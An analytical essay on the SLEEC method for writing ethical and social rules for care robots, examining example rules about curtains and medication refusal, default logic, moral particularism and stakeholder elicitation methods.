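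The paper's phrase "consent or assent" makes this easier to miss. Consent normally requires that a person understand what they are agreeing to and agree voluntarily. Assent is a weaker agreement that someone can give even without the capacity to consent. Speech recognition alone can detect at most assent. A team could improve the proxy by limiting how often the robot repeats a request, or by having it ask a human carer for help when the user's answers are inconsistent, but neither measure would guarantee a free and informed choice.

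A proxy can also be absent when the principle gives an agent no reason to withhold help. Calinescu and colleagues found this problem in a home-care robot's early rule for falls. Under that rule, the robot treated a lack of assent as a refusal of help, but an unconscious person cannot assent.

Even reliable consent would cover only part of autonomy. A user might still be able to button their own clothes but let the robot do it because it is quicker. The robot could ask permission every morning and obey every instruction, and after a year the user might no longer be able to dress without it. The robot would satisfy both of the paper's proxies for autonomy throughout, but neither covers the user's independence, which needs its own proxy, such as offering them the chance to do each step themselves.

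### Checking the proxies as a set

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, Ibo van de Poel (2013) gives engineers a way to look for such gaps. His *values hierarchy* has general values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A designer works down by specification, and can check the result by working back up and asking which norm, and ultimately which value, each requirement serves.

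He sets two criteria for moving from a value to norms. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be a sufficient response to it. Consent and instructions are both appropriate responses to autonomy, but they are not sufficient if the user's independence matters, as it surely does for a machine intended to help people live at home. The 2022 paper has no explicit test of this kind, though one would be easy to add.

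IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, applies the hierarchy to autonomy. One of its norms is to avoid steering users' decisions. The corresponding design requirements are to show people their options, inform them about each one, and set out the advantages and disadvantages. The guidance stresses that one layer can't be deduced from another, so another designer could reasonably arrive at different requirements.

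These requirements would change how the dressing robot offers a cardigan. It seeks consent if it holds up the blue one and asks "May I put this on you?", but it does more for the user's autonomy if it first shows them both cardigans and mentions that it is cold outside. To do this, it needs only the speaker and touch screen it already has.

Before building the hierarchy, a designer has to work out what the value means. A post from Delft Design for Values (2018) argues that van de Poel's 2013 paper undervalued this work, and welcomes his later, fuller treatment of it. The SLEEC process covers it in the scoping questions about a principle's extent and essence, but stakeholders discuss those questions after they have named the proxies. It would make more sense to ask them first, because people who have already settled on consent as a proxy are likely to describe autonomy in terms of consent.

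### How rules and capabilities shape each other

The robot with the faulty fall rule is called ALMI, after the project Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction. It is a mobile robot with an arm, and one of its tasks is to help a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a simple pasta dish. It brings the ingredients and reminds the user of steps such as boiling the water. The project team chose this task with prospective users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

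Nothing in that job requires the robot to know when lunch is. Later research into ALMI's normative requirements, however, led researchers to suggest four more capabilities, based on beneficence and autonomy:

- *MealTime*, an event in which a timer tells the robot that the user's scheduled meal time has arrived
- *InformUser*, an event in which the robot has another component notify the user
- *userOccupied*, a measure of whether the user is busy with a personal activity that the robot should not interrupt
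- *RemindLater*, an event in which the robot postpones the notification

An event is something that happens or that the agent does, while a measure is a value the agent can read when it needs to. Together, the four additions make it possible to write a rule that when meal time arrives, the agent must inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it must remind them later. The reminder is based on beneficence, since someone with a cognitive impairment may forget to eat, and the delay is based on autonomy, since a person on the phone to a friend may not want a robot to interrupt.

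The delay is the more demanding part because it requires more than a timer. To know whether someone is busy, the robot has to observe what they are doing, and the activities that most deserve to go uninterrupted are often private. A capability added to respect the user's autonomy could therefore reduce their privacy. The rule also sets no time limit on the later reminder, so a user who is busy all afternoon might miss lunch.

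Cameras raise the same difficulty more directly, because a camera brings in one norm that restricts its use and another that calls for more equipment. Calinescu and colleagues note that a care robot may need a camera to recognise residents or to see that a vulnerable person has fallen, but that its presence immediately creates privacy concerns for the user and any bystanders. They argue that once the robot can recognise that someone is unwell, its duty of care means that it should also be able to summon help, for example by alerting support staff.

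A different device can sometimes ease the problem. The dressing robot's smart watch can detect falls without filming anyone, which makes it attractive in a bathroom, but it only works if the user is wearing it. The team would have to decide whether a camera's extra protection justifies the intrusion, and the answer may differ between rooms.

If the team cannot write a satisfactory rule with the agent's current capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues say it should revise them. The team may add a missing sensor or remove a troublesome one, and then has to reconsider the rules that depend on it. This can fail because the new sensor may be too expensive or may not exist, and a robot without its camera may no longer be useful enough to build. If the team cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, they recommend stopping the project, which they consider a valid outcome of the process.

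## Conflicts between principles and the exceptions that settle them

The preliminary rule about the curtains is based only on autonomy. In stages 3 to 5 of the 2022 method, stakeholders add exceptions to it.

### From a concern to a finished rule

In Stage 3, the team looks for SLEEC concerns. The obvious one for the curtain rule is privacy. The team notes it but keeps the rule, which still gives the right answer most of the time. To find less obvious concerns, Townsend and colleagues suggest formal impact assessments, such as those for data protection, bias and human rights. They also list six headings to check: privacy, autonomy, dignity, explainability and transparency, beneficence, and non-maleficence. Their analysis of the curtain rule never returns to dignity, although being seen naked from the street surely affects dignity as much as privacy.

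A concern becomes a *normative conflict*, the subject of stage 4, only if the robot cannot meet both demands. Suppose the robot should tell the user about a missing garment while visitors are in the room. It can show the message on its touch screen, so the privacy concern doesn't lead to a conflict. The curtains can lead to one, because the robot can't both open them and leave them shut.

Stakeholders then judge which principle has more *salience*, meaning importance in this context. Townsend and colleagues quote a more exact version of the question from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks about the gains and losses actually at stake. In that version, stakeholders decide whether being seen undressed through this window is worse than having the robot refuse this request, without having to decide whether privacy matters more than autonomy in general. The answer could differ between a window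 facing a high hedge and one beside a bus stop.

The paper also describes a salient norm as "particularly noticeable, important, or prominent", which conflates how noticeable a norm is with how important it is. The slow frustration of living with a machine that refuses instructions is harder to picture in a meeting than a naked person at a window, but it may matter more.

In the paper's example, privacy wins. The team adds a defeater under which the robot leaves the curtains shut if the user is undressed, and explains why. (The paper's outline places the writing of defeaters in stage 5, but its worked example starts it in stage 4. The result is the same.)

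In stage 5 the team labels the rule by type, in this case ethical and social, and records its *impact* on each principle as positive, negative or neutral. It also rates how severe each impact is. Then the rule goes back to stage 3, where the team finds that the refusal itself could leave the user highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues rate this harm as severe and add a second exception. The finished rule is:

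The robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed. In that case it leaves them shut and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

The paper gives these impact marks for the two exceptions:

| Exception | Autonomy | Psychological health | Privacy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressed: keep shut and explain | − | − | + | + |
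| Highly distressed: open | + | + | − | No mark |

The marks don't include the severity ratings, so a later reader of the record can see that the distressed user loses privacy but not how serious the loss is, which is what Scanlon's question was about.

### Four cases, and the one that depends on order

The rule has two conditions, so there are four cases. The last column shows what would happen if the team reversed the exceptions, putting distress before undress.

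| User's state | Finished rule | Exceptions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, not highly distressed | Open | Open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Keep shut and explain | Keep shut and explain |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | Keep shut and explain |

Only the last case changes, so people in a meeting who disagree about the order need to discuss only what the robot should do for someone who is both undressed and highly distressed.

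In the table, a later exception overrides every earlier one whenever its condition holds. In ordinary English, the second "unless" could instead qualify only the exception just before it. The finished rule gives the same four results on either reading, but the reversed rule does not. If the undress exception qualified only the distress exception, the robot would open the curtains when the user was calm but undressed. A team that writes its rules in English should also write out the cases.

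### Should distress open the curtains?

Under the finished rule, if a naked and frantic user asks the robot to open the curtains, it does so, even though this exposes them to the street. This has some merit, since the user asked for it in their own home, panic is a real harm, and a human carer might do the same.

But the condition doesn't mention what caused the distress. A user may be crying because their arm is stuck in a sleeve. If they also ask for daylight, the robot opens the curtains, even though the refusal didn't upset them and opening the curtains won't free the arm. Wrongly opening the curtains is also worse than wrongly keeping them shut, because the robot can open them a minute later but can't undo an exposure. That is a reason to require strong evidence of distress before opening them, but "highly distressed" is vague.

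The exception also rewards getting upset, because the agent opens the curtains for a user who shouts but gives one who asks calmly only a refusal and an explanation. This would put people who keep their composure, whether by temperament or upbringing, at a disadvantage.

Anyone who wants the robot to protect people from exposing themselves has reason to object to the exception, because a user too distressed to think about the neighbours needs more protection than usual. Even a utilitarian, who has the best case for the exception, should want to know whether opening the curtains would end the distress.

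The robot has other options, and its main skill is dressing people. It could hold out a dressing gown, explain that it will open the curtains once the user is covered, and meanwhile call the support team by voice. An exception along these lines would protect both privacy and psychological health in most cases. Townsend and colleagues allow for such compromises in stage 4 but do not look for one here. Their exception needs more work before it could serve as a rule for an actual ground-floor bedroom, but they offer it mainly to show how a second pass works, and leave real trade-offs to stakeholders.

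### The rule in default logic

Townsend and colleagues base their exceptions on *default logic*, in which a rule supports its conclusion until something stronger opposes it. A review of the philosopher John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits the approach to Raymond Reiter, who added default rules to ordinary logic. Horty turns this into a theory of reasons. When the premise of a default holds, it is a reason for the conclusion, so the user's request is a reason to open the curtains.

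The basic version of his system has three parts. W is the set of known facts, D is a set of defaults, and < is an ordering in which δ < δ′ means that default δ′ has priority over default δ. Let R mean that the user has made the request, U that they are undressed, H that they are highly distressed, and O that the robot opens the curtains. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the finished rule becomes:

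- *Request*: R → O
- *Undress*: R ∧ U → ¬O
- *Distress*: R ∧ H → O
- Priorities: Request < Undress < Distress

We find out what follows by choosing a set S of defaults, which Horty calls a *scenario*, and testing each default against it. Prem(δ) is the premise of a default δ, Conc(δ) is its conclusion, Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of the defaults in S, and ⊢ means "logically implies".

- δ is *triggered* if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ), so that its premise holds.
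- δ is *conflicted* if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ), so that the scenario already rules out its conclusion.
- δ is *defeated* if there is a triggered default δ′ with δ < δ′ and Conc(δ′) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ), so that a stronger reason supports the opposite.

A default is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. An acceptable scenario contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. (Horty adds a condition to stop defaults from supporting themselves in a circle, which cannot happen here.)

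If R is the only fact, Request is binding and O follows. If the robot then learns U, Undress is also triggered and defeats Request, so ¬O follows instead of O. If the robot then learns H, Distress defeats Undress and O follows again. Swapping the priorities of Undress and Distress changes the result only when R, U and H are all true, as the table of cases shows.

The formal version also shows why the curtains open in that case. Under Horty's definition, Undress still defeats Request even though Distress has defeated Undress, so Distress is the only binding default. The curtains open because the user is upset, and the request alone would not have been enough. The paper's plus mark for autonomy is fair, since the user gets what they asked for, but respect for the user's choice does not produce the result.

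Horty also develops a version in which the priorities are conclusions of defaults, which fits the paper's view that salience depends on context. One default could rank Undress above Distress when the window faces a street, and another could reverse them when it faces a walled garden. The team still has to judge that the street makes this difference, because the logic only works out what follows from the defaults.

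### Opposing a reason and cancelling it

Philosophers distinguish two ways to defeat a reason. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion, while an *undercutting* defeater removes the support that the original reason gave. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) give the example of tracks that look like raccoon prints, which are evidence that raccoons have been in the back yard. If a camera ran all night and recorded no raccoons, that would rebut the evidence. If a neighbour's child had made the prints with a toy, that would undercut it, because the prints would no longer be evidence of raccoons.

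Distress is a rebutting defeater of the robot's reason to keep the curtains shut. The neighbours can still see in, so privacy still counts against opening them, but the harm from distress counts for more. Townsend and colleagues also suggest an exception for night-time when the lights are off, although they leave it out of the finished rule. Darkness is an undercutting defeater because undress is no longer a reason to keep the curtains shut if nobody can see in.

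Horty handles undercutting by letting one default exclude another. If N means that it is night and the lights are off, the new default is N → Out(Undress). When N holds, Undress is no longer triggered and cannot defeat Request, so Request is binding again and the agent opens the curtains because the user asked.

The difference matters in practice because the robot still has duties under a principle that has been rebutted. If it exposes a distressed user, it should keep the exposure short and offer to close the curtains once the user is calmer. It has no such duty when the room is dark. The impact marks could record the difference, with a minus for privacy in the distress case and a neutral mark when the room is dark. The paper mentions both kinds of defeater but does not specify in its finished rules which kind each exception is.

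### Why the list of exceptions stays open

A window cleaner on a ladder outside would be a good reason to keep the curtains shut, even if the user were frantic. If a relative had bullied the user into making the request, there would be reason to doubt whether it counted. Two yes-or-no conditions give the team four cases to consider, but ten give 1,024, and even those cover only the conditions somebody thought of. Townsend and colleagues accept that the rules can't cover every case, and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in "every conceivable set of circumstances".

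*Moral particularists* think this problem has a deeper cause than a shortage of time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the view to the observation that exceptions to principles are common and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. The curtain rule already has an exception to an exception. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues from *holism about reasons*, the claim that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but may not be if the remark would also be offensive. On Dancy's view, moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable stock of principles. The same entry calls principles "at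 best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

If people apply rules well only because they can also see when a rule no longer serves its purpose, a robot that has the rules without that ability will make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Arguing that a robot needs rules to make up for its lack of moral sensitivity therefore concedes a good deal to the particularist.

*Moral generalists* think morality is best understood through principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept for the sake of argument that holism is true, but deny that particularism follows, because how context changes a reason may itself follow rules. They argue that people could not learn to judge new cases well unless there were a finite number of possible reasons, each with a finite number of conditions that could cancel or enable it. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, they also ask particularists what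 makes pain or a promise special if anything could be a reason in a suitable context. Particularists often answer that some considerations are reasons by default, but McKeever and Ridge argue that most versions of this answer are implausible or do not solve the problem. The question matters in practice to a team writing rules, because the team would not know where to start if the colour of the curtains were as likely to matter as the user's wishes.

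Pekka Väyrynen's *hedged principles* fall between these positions. They include an "unless" or "provided that" clause, which can refer to the principle's point instead of listing every exception. For example, an undressed user could be a reason to keep the curtains shut provided that somebody might otherwise see the user. This clause covers darkness, height and frosted glass without naming any. But the robot has no sensor for whether somebody might see the user, so the team has to replace the hedge with conditions that the robot can detect, such as the third-floor exception in the rule for closing the curtains. The list of exceptions is then open-ended again.

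Richard Holton handles such exceptions by adding a clause he calls "That's it" to the principle. The principle about requests would then be that if the user asks for the curtains to be opened, *and that's it*, the robot should open them. "That's it" means that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. When the robot learns that the user is undressed, the clause becomes false, so the conclusion no longer follows, but the principle still stands. Holton calls his view *principled particularism*, which holds that every moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

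Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that the clause is viciously circular. A circle might arise because, to know that nothing overrides the principle about requests, one has to know whether the principle about privacy applies, and that principle has its own "that's it" clause. A person can often stop this regress by looking at the situation and judging that nothing else matters. A robot running a finite set of rules checks only the listed exceptions and, if none applies, acts as though "that's it" were true, so it ignores the window cleaner unless someone has written a rule about him.

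### Which of these views the method needs

Townsend and colleagues say in a footnote that they have not addressed the dispute between particularists and generalists, but they do lean towards particularism. They take the form of their rules from Väyrynen and others, describe both Holton and Horty as principled particularists, and reject the idea that anyone could complete a principle by writing all its exceptions into it.

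The method is incompatible with the strongest form of particularism, because a team that believed there were no defensible principles would have nothing to put into stage 1. But it needs only principles that usually hold and people who can recognise an exception, not McKeever and Ridge's complete set. Kuusela, in *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*, argues that even a particularist can draw a principle from a single real or imagined case and use it as a general presumption. The stakeholders do something similar when they imagine an undressed user at a window.

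Ross might have objected here, because he did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall. He did think that a reason keeps its force from case to case, but Garrett Cullity and Richard Holton treat that as a separate question from whether there are principles about overall verdicts, such as what is right. The curtain rule has to give a verdict every time, since the robot must either open the curtains or not. Exceptions make the rule less rigid, but the robot still acts on whatever verdict the current version gives.

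Alan Thomas, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, has argued separately that generalists set too high a standard for moral knowledge if they require people to rule out every possible defeater. This is plausible for a person, who can act on reasonable grounds and change course when something unexpected happens. It is less reassuring for a rule that a robot follows months after a team wrote it, because nobody with the team's judgement may be present.

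### When to stop looking

Since the list can't be complete, the team needs a reason to stop. Townsend and colleagues say the team may stop when it is reasonably obvious that the rule needs no further relevant refinement or, quoting Weinstock and colleagues (2013), when "no increase in confidence will result from further developing the argument".

They do not say who judges this. The natural candidates are the stakeholders who have just written the rule, but they are badly placed to do it. Late in a long meeting, they may be too tired to tell whether they have covered everything or just run out of patience. A group of similar people may also agree too early that nothing is missing. Taken literally, the confidence test would also let the team stop when another round of work would uncover bad cases, because finding them would lower everyone's confidence rather than increase it. A better test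 is whether another round would probably change the rule.

The debate about particularism also affects what a team can conclude from a long search that finds nothing new. If McKeever and Ridge are right that a finite number of considerations matter, the search is decent evidence that the team has found most of them. If Holton is right, the people involved may only have run out of examples.

The paper's own rules show what happens when the search for exceptions stops too soon. The rule for closing the curtains makes an exception for the third floor and above, but the rule for opening them does not. On the fifth floor, then, the robot leaves open curtains open while it undresses someone, but if the curtains are shut and the person asks for them to be opened, it refuses on grounds of privacy. The rules are inconsistent about whether height protects privacy well enough. Below the third floor,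 they may conflict directly when a distressed user asks for the curtains to be opened while being dressed, because the rule for closing them has no exception for distress. Software can find some conflicts of this kind, but so could someone reading the two rules side by side.

A team could also give the finished rule to people who did not help write it and ask them to describe a case in which the robot would do the wrong thing. Once the robot is in use, the team could review every time a carer overrode it or a user complained. Several unforeseen cases of the same kind would suggest that the team had missed something it could have found, though a single one would not always prove that it had been careless.

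The team could also ask two groups to search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one group finds ten concerns, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second group has found 40% of the first group's concerns. If it has also found 40% of all concerns, there are about 20 in total. The groups have found 14 between them, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and software inspectors have used the same method to estimate undiscovered faults. The estimate will usually be too low, because a concern that is hard for one group to see is probably hard for the other as well, but it is still a better guide than the team's confidence.

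### Conflicts that nobody can resolve

Sometimes the team understands the situation but still cannot say which principle matters more. In Horty's system, this happens when two opposed defaults are triggered and neither has priority. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans by default are not, there are two acceptable scenarios, and he is a pacifist in only one of them. Likewise, if the curtain rule sets no priority between Undress and Distress and the user is both undressed and highly distressed, one scenario supports opening the curtains and the other supports keeping them shut.

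Horty develops two logics of obligation for such cases. In one, the robot ought to open the curtains and also ought to keep them shut, which is a real dilemma. In the other, an action is obligatory only if every acceptable scenario supports it, so the robot has no obligation either way. Neither answer is enough for a robot, because even waiting has an effect. If it waits because the reasons are unresolved, the curtains stay shut, which protects privacy even though the reasoning didn't give privacy priority.

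Before treating a conflict as unresolvable, a team should check whether the options are just nearly equal. One test is to improve one option slightly, for example by having the robot open the curtains only halfway. If that small gain in privacy settles the matter, the options were close and the team may as well choose one. If people remain just as torn, they probably have no common measure for the two losses, and discussing the details further is unlikely to help.

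Townsend and colleagues accept that there are some deep moral conflicts people "may simply have to live with". They recommend identifying these cases and agreeing on a policy for them, but do not say what the policy should contain. A rule writer has several options:

- Choose the action that is easier to reverse. For the curtains, this means keeping them shut for the time being.
- Hand the decision to a person, for example by having the robot call the support team by voice.
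- Ask the user in advance, while they are calm and dressed, what they would want.
- Change the surroundings or the task so that the conflict does not arise. The robot could dress the user away from the window, or the family could hang a net curtain.

The last of these is often the best but is easy to overlook in a meeting about rules. It won't help when the conflict is within the user's own care, as when someone refuses medicine they need. Handing the decision to a person has limits too, because the support team may not answer or may be as torn as the people who wrote the rule. The policy therefore needs a fallback action and a time limit for reaching it. The record should show that the team chose the fallback without settling which principle matters more, so nobody later cites it as a finding that privacy outweighs distress.

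## How stakeholders' judgements are collected

Every stage of the 2022 method relies on stakeholders, but Townsend and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how participants were chosen or how sessions were run. Anyone repeating the exercise could reuse the four scoping questions but would have to design the rest of the sessions and the selection of participants from scratch.

### Who should be in the room

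Different people know about different parts of a rule. Suppose a team is deciding what a care robot should do when someone refuses their medicine:

- Users can explain what a refusal means. They may feel sick, have changed their mind or simply dislike taking orders from a machine.
- Carers and health professionals know how often people refuse, what usually helps and what happens if someone misses a dose.
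- Relatives and advocacy groups can speak for people who find it hard to speak for themselves, though relatives also have interests of their own.
- Lawyers know what the robot's operator may lawfully do.
- Ethicists can point out a principle that nobody has mentioned, or a clash with an earlier rule.
- Engineers know whether the robot can tell insulin from a vitamin tablet, or a refusal from a request to wait.
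- Community leaders and members of the public know local customs. Someone fasting for Ramadan may refuse a tablet at noon and gladly take it after sunset.

According to Calinescu and colleagues, people without technical training typically propose requirements that nobody can build, while engineers typically overlook the finer points of social and ethical requirements. In a joint meeting, each group can correct the other immediately. However, a resident may not want to contradict the nurse who looks after them, so a team should probably also talk to users separately.

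### The decision ladder

In their 2025 follow-up, Townsend and colleagues describe a technique in much more detail. They adapt the *decision ladder*, a diagram researchers have used to study how airline pilots and other experts make decisions. The ladder divides a decision into steps and helps a team see which steps a machine can take and which need a person.

The ladder is based on a theory Jens Rasmussen published in 1983, which distinguishes three levels of behaviour. *Skill-based* behaviour is automatic, like a practised driver's braking. In *rule-based* behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a rule learned from experience or instruction. In *knowledge-based* behaviour, no learned rule is enough, so the person has to compare options, predict their consequences and think about the goal.

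Townsend and colleagues apply the same levels to machines. A brake light works at the skill level, coming on when the driver presses the brake pedal. Adaptive cruise control works at the rule level, slowing the car to keep a safe distance from the one in front. They say machines cannot yet work at the knowledge level, though this is less true of recent systems based on language models, which can compare options and predict consequences.

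A reader of the ladder starts at the bottom left, climbs to the top and comes down on the right. Boxes represent the processing of information, and circles represent what someone knows as a result. In the paper's example, a care robot reminds a user to take their medicine and the user refuses:

| Part of the ladder | Level | In the medication case |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and alert | Skill | A timer signals that the medicine is due |
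| Information and system state | Rule | The robot tells the user, registers the refusal and identifies whether the medicine is critical |
| Consequences, options and goal | Knowledge | Stakeholders decide beforehand whether preventing harm or respecting autonomy comes first |
| Target state and task | Rule | The robot gives the medicine, with human support if necessary, or stands down |
| Procedure and execution | Skill | The robot carries out the detailed actions |

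Experienced people often skip the top of the ladder. A nurse who has seen a patient refuse the same tablet many times may go straight from recognising the situation to acting. The diagram can show two kinds of shortcut. A *shunt* goes from a processing step to a state of knowledge, and a *leap* goes from one state of knowledge to another. The shortcuts show an interviewer where to ask more questions, because the nurse may not mention options they stopped considering years ago.

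### From a refusal to four rules

The decision ladder for medication has two ways down instead of the usual one, because the right action depends on whether the medicine is critical. A person with diabetes who misses insulin may suffer serious harm, so the robot prioritises preventing harm. If the medicine is a vitamin tablet, the robot prioritises autonomy and stands down.

Townsend and colleagues then look for defeaters and add two more considerations, how urgent a critical medicine is and how often the user has refused a non-critical one, so there are now four ways to move down the ladder. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that morally relevant factors do not simply add up. For example, urgency matters a great deal for a critical medicine and hardly at all for a vitamin, so a team that gave it a fixed number of points would misjudge one of the two cases.

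The paper presents the four rules in English and then combines them into two rules in a formal language:

| Situation when the user refuses | Rule in English | Rule in the formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Critical medicine, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical medicine, medium urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
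| Critical medicine, low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 2 hours |
| Non-critical medicine, limit not reached | Do not give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Non-critical medicine, limit of 10 reached | Call support and reset the count | Call support and reset the count |

The English and formal versions differ in three of the five rows. At medium urgency, the user gets two hours under the English rule and one minute under the formal rule. At low urgency, the robot must wait the full two hours under the English rule but can act at any time within them under the formal rule. The formal rule fits the ladder better in this case, because the ladder's two hours are a deadline for giving the medicine. For non-critical medicine, the formal rule omits the ban on giving it, although that ban was the reason for putting autonomy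 first.

It is also unclear what should happen at the tenth refusal. In one passage, the robot calls support so that medical professionals know about the missed doses, but in another, the support team has to give the medicine. If someone has decided to stop taking vitamins, a phone call is reasonable, but sending a team to give them a tablet is not.

### Who supplied the judgements

Townsend and colleagues say that stakeholders provide the content of the rules, the defeaters and the order of priority. For the medication case, however, they report no stakeholder input and leave collecting it to future work. The medication ladder therefore illustrates how to record a judgement, but the judgement in it appears to be their own. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists did advise them on the format of the rules, recommending "when A then B unless C".

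The lack of input matters most for critical medicine. The rule requires the robot to give the medicine to someone who is refusing it, and urgency affects only how soon it does so. In England, an adult with the mental capacity to decide may refuse treatment even if refusing could kill them. A lawyer would probably have raised this, and a person with diabetes might have too. The team could then have added a measure for whether the user has that capacity, or had the robot call a clinician instead of giving the medicine itself. A nurse might also have asked how the robot would inject someone who was pulling their arm away.

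For future work, the authors suggest *semi-structured interviews*, in which the interviewer has a list of questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. They want to ask domain experts how they make such decisions and how an automated system could best help. They name the stakeholders as doctors, nurses and carers in one place, but include patients elsewhere. Interviewing only professionals would show how they deal with refusals, but not what it is like to have a refusal overruled.

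### Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance

Stakeholders may also favour their own interests. A nurse with too many patients has some reason to want a robot that gets patients to take their medicine without calling for help, while a patient may want one that accepts a refusal.

Townsend and colleagues therefore ask stakeholders to reason from behind a *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment that the political philosopher John Rawls made famous in 1971. In it, people choose principles for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, they do not know their own or anyone else's status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. In the medication case, a stakeholder would choose a rule without knowing whether they will be the nurse, the patient or the daughter paying for the robot.

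Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, proposed using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. He thought people would probably choose different principles for different kinds of AI, such as a consumer service and a system in public healthcare. For advanced AI, he expected them to lean towards principles that favour the worst-off.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five online experiments. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones, with help from an AI assistant. The other three players were bots, though only participants in the fourth experiment knew this.

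Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant, either to collect as many trees as possible by helping players with good fields or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some chose before they knew which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards. All expected a bigger harvest to earn them a bigger bonus.

| Experiment | Recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
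|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat, registered in advance | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game, registered in advance | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The second and third experiments are the best guide to the size of the effect because they were much larger than the others.

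The veil also made choices more stable. After the harvest, each participant imagined another round in a randomly chosen field and picked a principle again. In the second experiment, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off moved from a poor field to a good one, where that principle would cost them money. Among them, 66% of the veil group kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

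Participants' explanations fit this pattern. In the first experiment, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

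These results only partly support the instruction to stakeholders. In the experiments, participants behind the veil did not know their position, whereas a nurse in a meeting has to pretend not to know theirs. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that critics have long doubted whether people can set aside their social identity and experience in this way. It also isn't obvious that they should, since a team invites a nurse for their experience. A sensible compromise is for the nurse to use everything they know about missed insulin while ignoring which of the people involved they are.

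A harder problem is that the experiments were about sharing help among several people. In the medication case, the same person suffers the harm if the robot doesn't intervene and loses their autonomy if it does, so a principle of helping the worst-off favours neither option. The veil should be more useful when a rule sets one person's interests against another's, for example when a resident wants company on a walk and a busy carer wants the robot to take over.

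In their fifth experiment, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with plain labels and could no longer detect an effect on which principle people chose. With fewer than 200 people in the analysis, they may have missed a small effect. Even so, a facilitator who calls one option "protecting the patient" and the other "standing down" may influence the result.

### Value sensitive design and a nursing-home study

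*Value sensitive design*, developed by Batya Friedman and colleagues, is an older and broader approach to building human values into technology. It combines three kinds of investigation, and designers move back and forth between them. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, directly or indirectly, and which values are at stake. In the empirical investigation, they question or observe those people. In the technical investigation, they study how particular features support or hinder a value.

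Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, followed this approach for a robot that would fetch nursing-home residents and accompany them to therapy. They began conceptually, identifying residents, caregivers and therapists as direct stakeholders, and relatives and other staff as indirect ones. They then recruited 23 people: eight caregivers, five residents, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

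Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered six tasks, from receiving the assignment to handing the resident over at the therapy room. For each task, the interviewer first asked an open question about what mattered to the participant, both in current practice and with a robot. The interviewer then showed 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and the participant picked the three most important and explained why. Zhong and Schmiedel also ran two 90-minute focus groups. Nine people attended the first, mostly care staff and therapists. In the second, three residents and a member of staff discussed demonstrations that used an actual robot.

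One researcher marked 315 points in the transcripts and merged them into 104, and a colleague independently checked which values these expressed. The two ended up with 22 values. Participants had picked every card at least once, and their own answers added eight values that were not on the cards, including collaboration, efficiency and individuality. Individuality, which means meeting each person's needs and preferences, was the second most mentioned value, after competence. The researchers could easily have missed it if they had relied on the cards alone.

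How often people mention a value is a poor guide to how much weight they give it. Autonomy ranked low by number of mentions, yet every group agreed that when a resident refuses to go to therapy, the resident's decision should come before the staff's idea of good care. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". If the team had used the counts to set priorities, it would have ranked autonomy far too low for this decision.

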